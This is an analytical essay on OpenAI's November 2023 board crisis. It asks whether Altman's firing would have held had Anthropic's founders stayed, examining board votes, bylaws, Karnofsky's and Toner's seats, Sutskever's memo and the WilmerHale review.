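In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After his return Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, commented: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Guest and Meaker (2023) quote both remarks in the Wired article *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. An opinion piece in Scientific American, *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, called the nonprofit "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Neither article was about Anthropic's founders, but if the directors had no real power, the founders' presence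 would not have given them any.

In Salter's thread, Gwern argued from OpenAI's history that Altman had co-founded the company, recruited for it, voted for all its directors and designed the structure that allowed them to fire him, so they only ever had "the power that Altman gave them". Asked what the directors linked to effective altruism could have done, Gwern answered, "Not much, really." Carey objected that Amodei and others must have helped to set up the structure, but Gwern had seen no reporting of that. If Carey is right, Amodei could have explained its purpose to the staff with some authority.

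Employees' financial interests also favoured Altman. When the directors fired him, OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that would have let employees sell shares to outside investors. A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, describes how "superstakeholders", people with large claims on a company's future profits, push it towards profit whatever its legal form. On this account, an engineer with shares to sell would have wanted Altman back whoever was running research. The founders would presumably have held such claims too.

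Microsoft had power over OpenAI even without a board seat. On the Sunday of the crisis, Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, judged that Nadella had the decisive leverage. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* traces that leverage to 2018, when Musk stopped funding OpenAI and Altman had to find money for computing power elsewhere. Amodei wanted to train ever larger models, so as chief executive he would have needed Microsoft as much as Altman did.

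Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see a weakness in any company that raises money from profit-seeking investors and then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up, as they argue OpenAI and Anthropic both do. They use this risk to explain why Anthropic lets a supermajority of its investors remove the guardians. So when Anthropic's founders designed their own company, they gave investors a power that Microsoft never had at OpenAI.

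The safety faction was also divided. Sutskever changed sides within days of the firing, and with Amodei in charge of research, the split might have come before the firing. If Sutskever had spent three years resenting Amodei, he might never have turned against Altman, in which case the board would not have fired Altman.

This view is weak because it assumes the staff would have acted as they did in 2023. Nearly all of them backed Altman, but that was after Anthropic's founders had left and Altman had spent three more years hiring. If the founders had stayed and some staff had been loyal to them, far fewer people might have signed the letter.

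### Four questions that divide the views

The three views differ mainly on who would have had the votes, what the directors would have known, who could have replaced Altman, and whether staff and Microsoft would have accepted the result. The table lists the answers each view depends on.

| | No crisis in November 2023 | The firing holds | Altman returns anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | A majority removes Altman in 2020 or 2021, or enforces a deal between him and Amodei | A majority fires Altman and stays united under pressure | Any majority that fires him gives way, or none forms |
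| **Knowledge** | Directors hear the complaints early enough to act on them | Directors can explain the firing on the first day | Better evidence does not change what staff and Microsoft want |
| **Successor** | Amodei, if Altman goes early; nobody, if a deal holds | Amodei is willing, and most researchers trust him | Amodei divides the staff, or Microsoft prefers Altman |
| **Acceptance** | Staff and Microsoft go along with a change at a much smaller company | Enough staff stay, and Microsoft keeps paying | Enough staff threaten to leave, or Microsoft withdraws its support |

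The firing holds only if all four answers are favourable. If each had an independent two-in-three chance, that would happen about one time in five. The real odds would be better, because a good explanation and a trusted successor would both have made acceptance more likely. But Altman returns if either staff or Microsoft refuses to accept the firing, and in 2023 both refused. An early settlement would have met less resistance from either, but the directors would have needed the votes for it well before Sutskever thought he had them.

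## Who would have sat on the board

Holden Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI's nonprofit from 2017 to 2021, and he left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was building a competitor. He would not have had that reason to leave if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. None of the founders sat on the board themselves, so keeping them at the company would not have directly added a vote. The directors fired Altman with exactly the number of votes they needed, so one more or one fewer director could have changed the outcome.

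### How Karnofsky came to the board

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation made a counterproposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended an unrestricted grant of $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. The foundation expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for serious study of the policy problems ahead.

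OpenAI may have offered Karnofsky the board seat fairly casually. In a forum thread titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky summed up Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." The commenter said Karnofsky spent his time on the board "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and getting the other leaders to think about them. The commenter was unsure what they could legally make public, and gave no example of a decision that Karnofsky had changed.

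Open Philanthropy also disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who joined OpenAI the following year, and he lived with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disclosure before the foundation published it, so OpenAI knew when it accepted Karnofsky as a director that he would become the brother-in-law of one of its senior researchers.

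### Karnofsky's exit and Toner's arrival

Karnofsky remained a director for most of 2021, after the founders had left at the end of 2020 and while his wife and her brother were setting up Anthropic. OpenAI never announced his resignation. Loeber's essay *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, from the day after Altman's firing, is the best record of the dates. It reconstructs the board's membership from the charity's tax filings and archived copies of its website.

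OpenAI announced Helen Toner's appointment on 8 September 2021. For some weeks afterwards, its website still listed Karnofsky but not Toner. Between October and November, Toner's name replaced Karnofsky's. The tax filing for 2021 names both, but as Loeber points out, it lists everyone who was a director at any time in the year. Toner and Karnofsky may have overlapped for a few weeks or not at all.

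If Helen Toner was Holden Karnofsky's replacement, she would not have joined the board had he stayed. Loeber thought Karnofsky had picked her. She had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, and she joined the board just as he was leaving. But OpenAI (2021) mentioned neither Karnofsky nor a vacancy when it announced her appointment, and Altman and Brockman both welcomed her for her knowledge of AI policy and safety. The board had also been growing, as Will Hurd had joined in May without anyone leaving. And since Open Philanthropy's claim to the seat had ended with its grant, Karnofsky could at most have nominated her.

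The most likely explanation is that Karnofsky knew by the summer that he would have to leave, and that the other directors chose Toner because she had similar concerns and he could vouch for her. They also had reason to want an expert on AI policy, since the company had just lost Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had run its policy work. If those two and Karnofsky had stayed, the board would have needed Toner much less. She might have joined anyway, as Hurd did, but a board with Karnofsky instead of her is more likely than a board with both.

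### Whether a vice president's husband could have stayed

Karnofsky's earlier service was a precedent for his keeping his seat. He was a director for all of his wife's time at OpenAI, from 2018 to 2020, including when Altman was writing to the board about her brother's promotion.

The directors also tolerated other people's conflicts of interest. Shivon Zilis stayed on the board after her colleagues learned of her relationship with Musk, who had left in 2018 after a fight for control. Brockman testified in 2026 that the directors had voted on whether she should stay. "We trusted her to keep the Elon conflict under control," he said, according to Newswav. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat while his company built Poe, a chatbot platform that used OpenAI's models and competed with OpenAI. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he started working on Poe.

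Zilis's position became impossible only when Musk founded a rival. In her deposition, quoted in TechYes' *Musk altman trial shivon zilis testimony* (2026), she recalled that Altman called to say he had heard about Musk's plans, and that she told him it was time to resign if they were true. She texted a friend that when the father of your children starts a competing company "there is nothing to be done", as Fortune (2026) reported. Karnofsky's case was very similar. The board accepted both family ties until the relative became a competitor, and Karnofsky's for some months after that. If the Amodeis had stayed, there would have been no competitor in Karnofsky's case.

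Karnofsky's position would have become more awkward, though, as OpenAI grew. He has since written that his wife holds equity in the company. This mattered little in 2019, but by 2023 the shares were worth a great deal. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and Brockman and Sutskever both had one. If the directors had counted his wife's shares as his, Karnofsky would have been the third. Three was acceptable on a board of nine, but it would have been half of the six-member board in the summer of 2023, and anyone who wanted him gone could have cited the rule.

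The obvious compromise would have been for Holden Karnofsky to recuse himself from particular votes. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, filed with California's attorney general in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), would not have required this. Their conflict-of-interest clause covers contracts and transactions in which a director has an interest, and leaves everything else to a separate policy. But the other directors would have had good grounds to ask him to sit out a vote on firing his wife's boss, and better grounds if his brother-in-law was likely to get the job.

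This problem would have been worst under Amodei's terms, which were the likeliest way to keep the founders. Dario Amodei would have bypassed Altman and reported directly to a board that included his sister's husband, Karnofsky. Altman would have had a strong argument for accepting only one of these arrangements, and Amodei could have conceded the seat without losing much if someone like Toner took it. So in the most plausible version where the founders stay, Karnofsky may still leave the board at about the time he really did, but for a different reason.

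### From nine directors to six

At the end of 2021 the board had nine members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, Zilis, Hurd and Reid Hoffman. Three left in the first seven months of 2023. Hoffman left in January, saying his investments might create conflicts, although a commenter under Loeber's essay, citing Semafor, wrote that Altman had forced him out. Zilis resigned on 23 March. Hurd resigned on 13 July to run for president and dropped out three months later.

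The board would probably have shrunk in much the same way if the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, because Hoffman's investments, Musk's new company and Hurd's campaign had little to do with Anthropic.

The board stayed small because the directors could not agree on anyone new. The New York Times report that Willison quoted describes more than a year of feuding, partly over who should fill the empty seats. The bylaws help explain how this could go on for so long. Electing a director takes a majority of the directors voting, and the chairman has no casting vote, so a proposal fails if six directors split three to three. Sitting directors also keep their seats until the others elect a successor.

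These departures gave Sutskever the board he had been waiting for. Within a day of the firing, Loeber wrote that it would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board.

The vote count only partly supports Loeber. With one of the three on the board, there would have been seven directors, and the four who fired Altman would still have been a majority. Stopping them would have taken two of the three, since four votes out of eight are not a majority. A single extra director could have made a difference only by talking one of the four out of it or by warning Altman.

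The three might not all have sided with Altman, either. At the trial, Zilis said that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors first, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She had also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. As the mother of Musk's children, she had an obvious reason to dwell on these complaints. But she sent Altman an affectionate text after he was fired, and it is hard to say how she would have voted.

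### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and several co-authors published "Decoding Intentions", a paper for her centre at Georgetown about how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. "Decoding Intentions" argues that a promise convinces people when whoever makes it would lose something by making or breaking it. It cites, among other examples, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a comparable product, and treats this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

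Altman objected, and Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions. According to a source of BNN Bloomberg (2023), one of his worries was that the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating OpenAI, might take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper problems. That was a reasonable worry for a chief executive, but the trouble came when he then spoke to directors separately. Several people told Bloomberg that he misrepresented the directors' views to one another and suggested that the others agreed Toner should resign. In The Star's version of the report, *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), one of them said he had quoted McCauley as saying that Toner obviously had to go.

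Toner said much the same in a 2024 podcast. Marcus's *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* quotes her as saying that Altman started "lying to other board members in order to push me off the board". Someone familiar with Altman's side told the New Yorker that he admitted to having been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anybody.

In his deposition, Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. He had discussed Toner's leaving with Altman, and at least at one point had supported it, a few weeks before he voted with Toner to fire Altman. Sutskever gained nothing by admitting this, since it makes him look inconsistent. So Altman had some basis for telling the other directors that Toner had lost support, even if his alleged claim about McCauley was false.

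Altman still needed one more vote, from either D'Angelo or McCauley, because removing Toner took four of the six votes and he, Brockman and Sutskever made only three. If he did use McCauley's name, he was presumably trying to persuade D'Angelo. With Toner gone, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats, the temporary majority Gwern thought Altman was after.

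Without Anthropic, Toner could still have criticised the release of ChatGPT, though she would have had no rival to praise. If Karnofsky had been in her seat, there would have been no such paper. This weakens the idea that the founders' presence would have helped the directors, because the quarrel over the paper gave them a rare chance to compare notes and check for themselves whether Altman had told the truth. Toner called it "another example", so it was not their only reason for removing him, but it was recent and they had all been involved.

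Altman would have had a different, and probably better, argument against Karnofsky than he had against Toner. Toner's tie to Anthropic was thin. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about it, she had to trace it from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, and then to his wife. With Karnofsky on the board, Altman could have pointed out that a supposedly independent director was married to an OpenAI vice president.

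Karnofsky would also have been a bigger target for people who disliked effective altruism. The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI executives on a Slack channel that included Sutskever discussed their fear of being portrayed in the press as "a bunch of effective altruists". Toner was a problem for them partly because she had once worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded.

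### Counting the votes

Under the 2016 bylaws, the board can act in two ways. At a meeting with a quorum (more than half of the directors in office), a majority of those present decides. Each director has one vote and must get at least 48 hours' notice by phone or email, or four days' by post. Without a meeting, the board can act only if every director agrees in writing, and Altman would never have agreed.

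But the directors are also the charity's legal members, and as members, a majority of them can remove a director in writing. So four of the six directors could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the only remaining directors, dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written agreement.

The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors and the board later had nine, so OpenAI changed the bylaws at some point, but it kept the majority rule. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. Since then, firing the chief executive has required two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors.

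The table shows what a majority in writing would have required on each version of the board. It assumes that Karnofsky would have judged Altman as Toner did, that D'Angelo and McCauley would have voted as they did, and that Altman and Brockman would not have voted for the firing.

| Board in November 2023 | Votes needed | If Sutskever votes to fire Altman | If Sutskever sides with Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
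| The actual board | 4 of 6 | 4, passes | 3, fails |
| Karnofsky in Toner's place, voting | 4 of 6 | 4, passes | 3, fails |
| Karnofsky in Toner's place, recused | 4 of 6 | 3, fails | 2, fails |
| Karnofsky and Toner, both voting | 4 of 7 | 5, passes | 4, passes |
| Karnofsky and Toner, Karnofsky recused | 4 of 7 | 4, passes | 3, fails |

If Karnofsky had kept his seat and Toner had never joined, the directors who fired Altman could at best have matched the actual result, and they would have lost if Karnofsky had recused himself. His marriage to Daniela Amodei would have made his vote less certain than Toner's, so the safety faction would have been better off with Toner.

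The directors could have got round Karnofsky's recusal by holding a meeting. If he had left the room, five directors would have been present, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have been a majority. But if the rules on meetings were still those of 2016, Altman and Brockman would have had two days' notice, which the directors badly wanted to avoid. Sutskever said he had kept his memo from Altman because, if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". With two days to persuade D'Angelo and Sutskever, Altman might well have done so, since Sutskever had sided with him about Toner only weeks before.

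Karnofsky's presence turns a failure into a success in only one row. With both him and Toner voting on the board, the directors would not have needed Sutskever's vote. This could have mattered, because Sutskever had thought Amodei's demands unfair and would have been less likely to turn against Altman with Anthropic's founders still at OpenAI.

One reason not to make too much of this row is that Altman would have acted differently. A board on which Toner, Karnofsky, McCauley and D'Angelo held four of seven seats would have been dangerous to him long before November, and he would have tried harder to keep his friends on it. If Hoffman had stayed, there would have been eight directors, and the four would have needed Sutskever's vote to reach a majority of five. If Altman really did push Hoffman out, he would have had a strong reason not to in this scenario.

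Second, four directors out of seven could have elected new colleagues, so the deadlock that lasted through 2023 would not have existed. Altman could not have hoped to win control of the board by removing one member. The directors would have had time to add a few experienced people and to put limits on Altman, rather than firing him in a secretive, hurried vote as the actual board did. This supports the view that there would have been no crisis in November 2023.

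Amodei's terms could also have changed the vote count, because Brockman was the person Amodei could not work with. Brockman might have kept his board seat as a co-founder after leaving the company. If he had lost it and nobody had replaced him, the board would have had five directors in November 2023, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo would have been a majority. Brockman's exit would then have helped the safety faction more than Karnofsky's staying. But Altman would surely have asked for another ally on the board in exchange, and in 2021 he would probably have got one.

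An early removal looks much harder. At the end of 2020 the board had eight directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Hoffman, Zilis, D'Angelo, McCauley and Karnofsky. Firing Altman in writing would have taken five votes. Without Altman and Brockman, the founders would have needed Karnofsky and four of the other five directors, or all five if Karnofsky had stood aside. One of those five, Sutskever, was still loyal to Altman at the time. If the founders did appeal to the board, as the Times reported, Karnofsky was the director most likely to agree with them. But he also had the clearest conflict of interest and would have been under great pressure to stand aside, because the complaint came from his own family.

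All of this assumes that Karnofsky would have wanted Altman gone. He had more reason than most to believe the Amodeis. But he was a director during the dispute over the Microsoft deal in 2019 and the quarrels of 2020, and Altman was still chief executive when Karnofsky left the board. In 2017 his foundation had described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Two or three more years of hearing about Altman from his wife might have changed his mind. Or he might have kept to what seems to have been his view of the job, that he could do more good by staying on speaking terms with Altman.

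Another vote would also have made little difference after the firing. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, and when Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still outnumbered him three to one. They could legally have kept refusing indefinitely to take Altman back, but they gave way despite their majority, which Karnofsky would only have increased to four to one.

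## Whether the board would have known more and prepared better

The directors' majority did them little good because they never convinced the staff that they had a good reason to fire Altman. They had reasons, but they had assembled the case in secret, much of it from one executive's screenshots, and kept most of it from the public. Dario Amodei had taken notes on Altman for years before he left. If he and the other founders had stayed, the directors might have had a stronger case, and had it earlier.

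### The reasons for the firing

The directors have never named a decisive incident. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley told the jury of three "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by OpenAI's own senior managers.

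The best-known complaint is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 without telling the board first. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", as Robertson and colleagues noted in court. Altman's defenders answer that nobody expected much of ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-3.5, which had been available for more than eight months, and an employee told The Atlantic that when colleagues bet on how many people would use it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000. Managers who expected so little might honestly have thought the release too minor to mention to the board.

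The OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to explain away. The fund invested money from Microsoft and other partners, and Altman legally owned it. Toner says he never told the directors this, although he regularly called himself a board member with no financial interest in the company. Field and Lopatto's (2026) account of Toner's testimony, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, gives the fund as the main reason for the firing. OpenAI has replied that Altman had no personal investment in the fund, that putting it in his name was the quickest way to start, and that it always meant the arrangement to be temporary. He gave up ownership by April 2024. Even if all of that is true, the directors needed to know, because only a minority of them could hold a financial stake.

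Toner also says Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. In an episode Mowshowitz quotes from the New Yorker, an employee stopped McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

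Another episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. When asked whether he had told the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that this had happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

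The directors had learned some of this themselves. They knew when they had heard about ChatGPT and what Altman had told them about his finances, and in October 2023 they compared notes on his attempt to remove Toner. They depended on other people to learn what went on among the executives.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Toner testified that the firing began with Sutskever, who came to her with serious concerns about Altman. He then talked to all three independent directors, and one or more of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He replied with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of lying consistently, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Techzine's *OpenAI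 CEO under fire*, drawing on the New Yorker, describes the material as seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, which may be the two memos together.

At the trial Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His deposition makes the effort sound less thorough. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also gave him the memo's claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard that from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Murati was also his only source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Asked why he had not checked that with Brockman, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

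Sutskever said he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". These admissions help OpenAI, and Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that he holds a stake in the company worth about $7 billion. But they also embarrass him, and he did not take back the accusation.

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of grievances from September 2022 that Murati apparently gave to Altman directly. She wrote that his "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her so that she would not hear them from others. In her deposition she stood by the list but called her concerns "completely management related". In 2023 she had gone further, telling staff that she did not feel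 comfortable about Altman "leading us to AGI", according to Karen Hao's reporting, which Fortune (2025) cites.

When the directors needed Murati to repeat her criticisms, she held back. Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" and said she had no interest in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had influenced the firing. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner lost her seat over the affair and may be too quick to blame Murati. Murati explained that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

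### A rushed inquiry

Murati was right that the process was poor. Sutskever's memo suggested several people the directors might talk to, including the OpenAI managers Bob McGrew, Nick Ryder and Peter Welinder. Sutskever was not aware of any director doing so and did not remember any discussion of it. He had not approached Jason Kwon himself, the colleague whose opinion about the safety board Altman had allegedly misreported to Murati. A conversation with Kwon could have tested one of the memo's most serious accusations.

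Toner conceded that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side, pulled their personnel files, or asked Microsoft or any other investor for input. Sutskever, who had sat on the board longer than any of the three colleagues he was criticising, said in his deposition that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced "in board matters". At the trial he added that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports.

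The directors' excuse for not learning more or preparing better is that they needed secrecy. Any witness might have warned Altman, and they thought he would talk his way out of trouble if he had the chance. Toner told The TED AI Show in 2024 that he could always find "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors confronted him in a tense call after the firing. People on the call told the New Yorker that when the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he said, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it.

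### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale, the law firm that Taylor and Summers hired after Altman's return, conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the firing
- the directors' announcement had described their decision and reasons accurately
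- concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors, customers and business partners had not prompted the decision
- the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer
- they had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company
- they had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal"

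Taylor also told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024).

Both sides could take comfort from this. The announcement had accused Altman of not being candid, and the review accepted that this was the directors' real reason. The summary does not settle whether he had in fact been candid, and Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that it "stopped short" of explaining where the loss of trust came from. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal also does little to show whether firing him was sensible, since boards may dismiss a chief executive for much less.

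OpenAI did not publish a full report. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Shivon Zilis testified that the firm's silence about what had happened worried her more than anything else in the affair, though she was a friendly witness for Musk.

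Toner and McCauley continued the argument in The Economist in May 2024, writing that, in their experience, self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers replied there that they did not accept their claims about events at OpenAI. They said the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had already examined.

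McCauley and Toner both maintained their accounts under oath. McCauley testified that people at OpenAI had copied Altman's behaviour until there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit".

Taylor and Summers were defending the chief executive their board had endorsed, and Altman's openness during the six months after he was fired over doubts about his candour is weak evidence of how open he had been in earlier years. On safety, the two sides were partly addressing different claims. Toner claimed that Altman had misled the directors about safety procedures, among other things, not that a dangerous product had forced them to act. A review could easily classify her complaint as a loss of trust.

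### What the founders could have added

Sutskever's memo already mentioned two of Anthropic's founders, listing "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya" under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other". Sutskever had heard about the quarrel between Daniela Amodei and Murati only from Murati. If both Amodeis had still worked at OpenAI, the directors could have asked them what happened, though asking would have carried the same risk of alerting Altman.

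Dario Amodei's 200 pages of notes would have been better evidence than the screenshots in some respects, because he had taken part in the conversations he described in them. The directors could also have checked two of the most damaging episodes by reading the merger clause in the Microsoft contract and asking the executive Altman had named as his source for the Amodeis' supposed plot.

However, the notes would not have given the board a single scandal to announce. The New Yorker, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, found no "smoking gun" in either Amodei's notes or Sutskever's memos. Both described many small deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people, each of which might be dismissed on its own.

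A second collection would still have been valuable because it would have come from someone else. Much of what the directors knew about Altman's treatment of his executives came from Murati, either in person or through Sutskever, so his memo did less to confirm her account than its length suggested. Amodei and Sutskever were never close, and Sutskever thought Amodei's demands were unfair, so they had little reason to help each other. If both had separately told the directors that Altman lied to them, the accusation would have been hard to dismiss as one executive's grudge.

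Karnofsky also objected when OpenAI created its capped-profit company. He thought the deal undervalued the nonprofit and, according to notes from the time cited by the New Yorker, voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might give someone a reason to investigate the new structure. The minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. If the notes are right, he knew firsthand that the board's records could be wrong, which no other director is known to have claimed. But he kept his seat for another two years and Altman kept his job, so the incident cannot have seemed decisive to Karnofsky at the time.

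The founders would also have changed what the board heard from day to day. Under Dario Amodei's terms, the head of research would have reported to the directors and would surely have known that ChatGPT was coming. Daniela Amodei, as vice president of safety and policy, would probably have known which models had passed their reviews. McCauley would not have had to learn about the test in India from an employee who stopped her as she was leaving.

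Better information would have weakened part of the case against Altman, though. One of the directors' main complaints was that he made it impossible for them to supervise the company. With Amodei reporting to them, they could have supervised research without depending on Altman, and his omissions would have done less harm. They would have caught more of his misstatements, but they could also have responded by relying on Amodei instead of firing Altman. This is better evidence that there would have been no crisis in November 2023 than that the firing would have held.

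If the founders had stayed on the same terms, the board would have gained less. The Amodeis would have reported to Altman and had to go behind his back to reach the board, as he had already accused them of doing. They would also have had no obvious way to find out who legally owned the startup fund.

### Why the directors might not have listened

Three of the four directors who fired Altman (Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley) were already on the board in 2020, when the founders' complaints about him apparently reached it, and Altman stayed. Toner joined later. The best reason to doubt that the founders' evidence would have made much difference is that these three had already had some chance to act on it.

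The directors might have taken the same evidence more seriously in 2023. By then Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT and the fund from them, and some of the founders' complaints would have looked like early examples of this. Toner has said that it took years of small incidents before all four concluded that they could not believe him. With three or four more years of incidents from the founders, they might have reached that conclusion by the spring of 2023. But Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd were leaving the board at about that time, and the votes to remove him would have been harder to find before they left.

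Dario Amodei's ambitions would also have counted against him. He had wanted to run all of research and wanted Brockman out, and he would have been the obvious candidate for Altman's job. Murati could at least say that she had not asked for the job. Altman could have told the directors, and later the staff, that the Amodeis were plotting against him again. Some of Amodei's notes concern snubs over status, like the meeting with Obama, and would have made that accusation easy to believe.

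If Anthropic's founders had stayed, the directors might also not have had Sutskever and Murati as witnesses. Sutskever resented Dario Amodei's demands and might not have written a memo that was most likely to benefit Amodei. Murati had quarreled at least once with Daniela Amodei. Without the promotion she received after Dario left, she might have seen less of what Altman did, or decided that he was a better boss than the alternative. The directors would then have had Dario's notes instead of Murati's screenshots, and their case would still have rested on one aggrieved executive.

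### Whether the board would have explained itself

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, the directors "failed to persuade executives and employees" that Altman had to go. On Sunday they issued a second statement, hardly more specific than Friday's, saying that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. By then, McCauley testified, the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

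Lack of evidence was not why the directors stayed silent. They could have told the staff on the first day about ChatGPT, the startup fund and the inaccurate information on safety, all of which Toner described in public six months later. They did explain themselves in private. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Another 200 pages of notes would have given them more evidence that they did not share with the staff.

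The directors probably had several reasons for staying silent. The most detailed accusations in the memo came from Murati, who told Microsoft that she was "not putting [her] name" on what seems to have been the Sunday statement. Small deceptions also look petty in a press release. The directors had poor legal advice, by Sutskever's account. They also saw no need for a public defence because they did not expect a revolt. Sutskever had thought the employees would not "feel strongly either way".

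The founders could have corrected that last mistake. They had been at OpenAI in 2017, when talk of resignations was enough to end Brockman's plan to sell AGI to governments, and they had led a walkout in 2020, so they knew how much power the staff had. A warning from them to expect a revolt would have helped the directors more than additional documents, because the directors might then have prepared an explanation and people to deliver it.

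Amodei could have delivered it if he had been willing to. His record suggests he might not have been, since he did not call Altman dishonest in public until after the crisis. But he was running a competitor by then, and anything he said would have sounded like marketing. OpenAI also made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing their vested shares. Altman apologised for the clause in 2024 and said OpenAI had never enforced it. If the founders signed such agreements, these may also have kept them quiet. As employees they would have had neither constraint, but they would have been accusing a man who might be their boss again within days.

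## Whether Dario Amodei could have replaced Altman

On Thursday 16 November 2023, before telling Altman he was fired, the four directors signed a document that ended his employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported from the trial. By Sunday night they had replaced her with Emmett Shear, who held the job until Altman returned.

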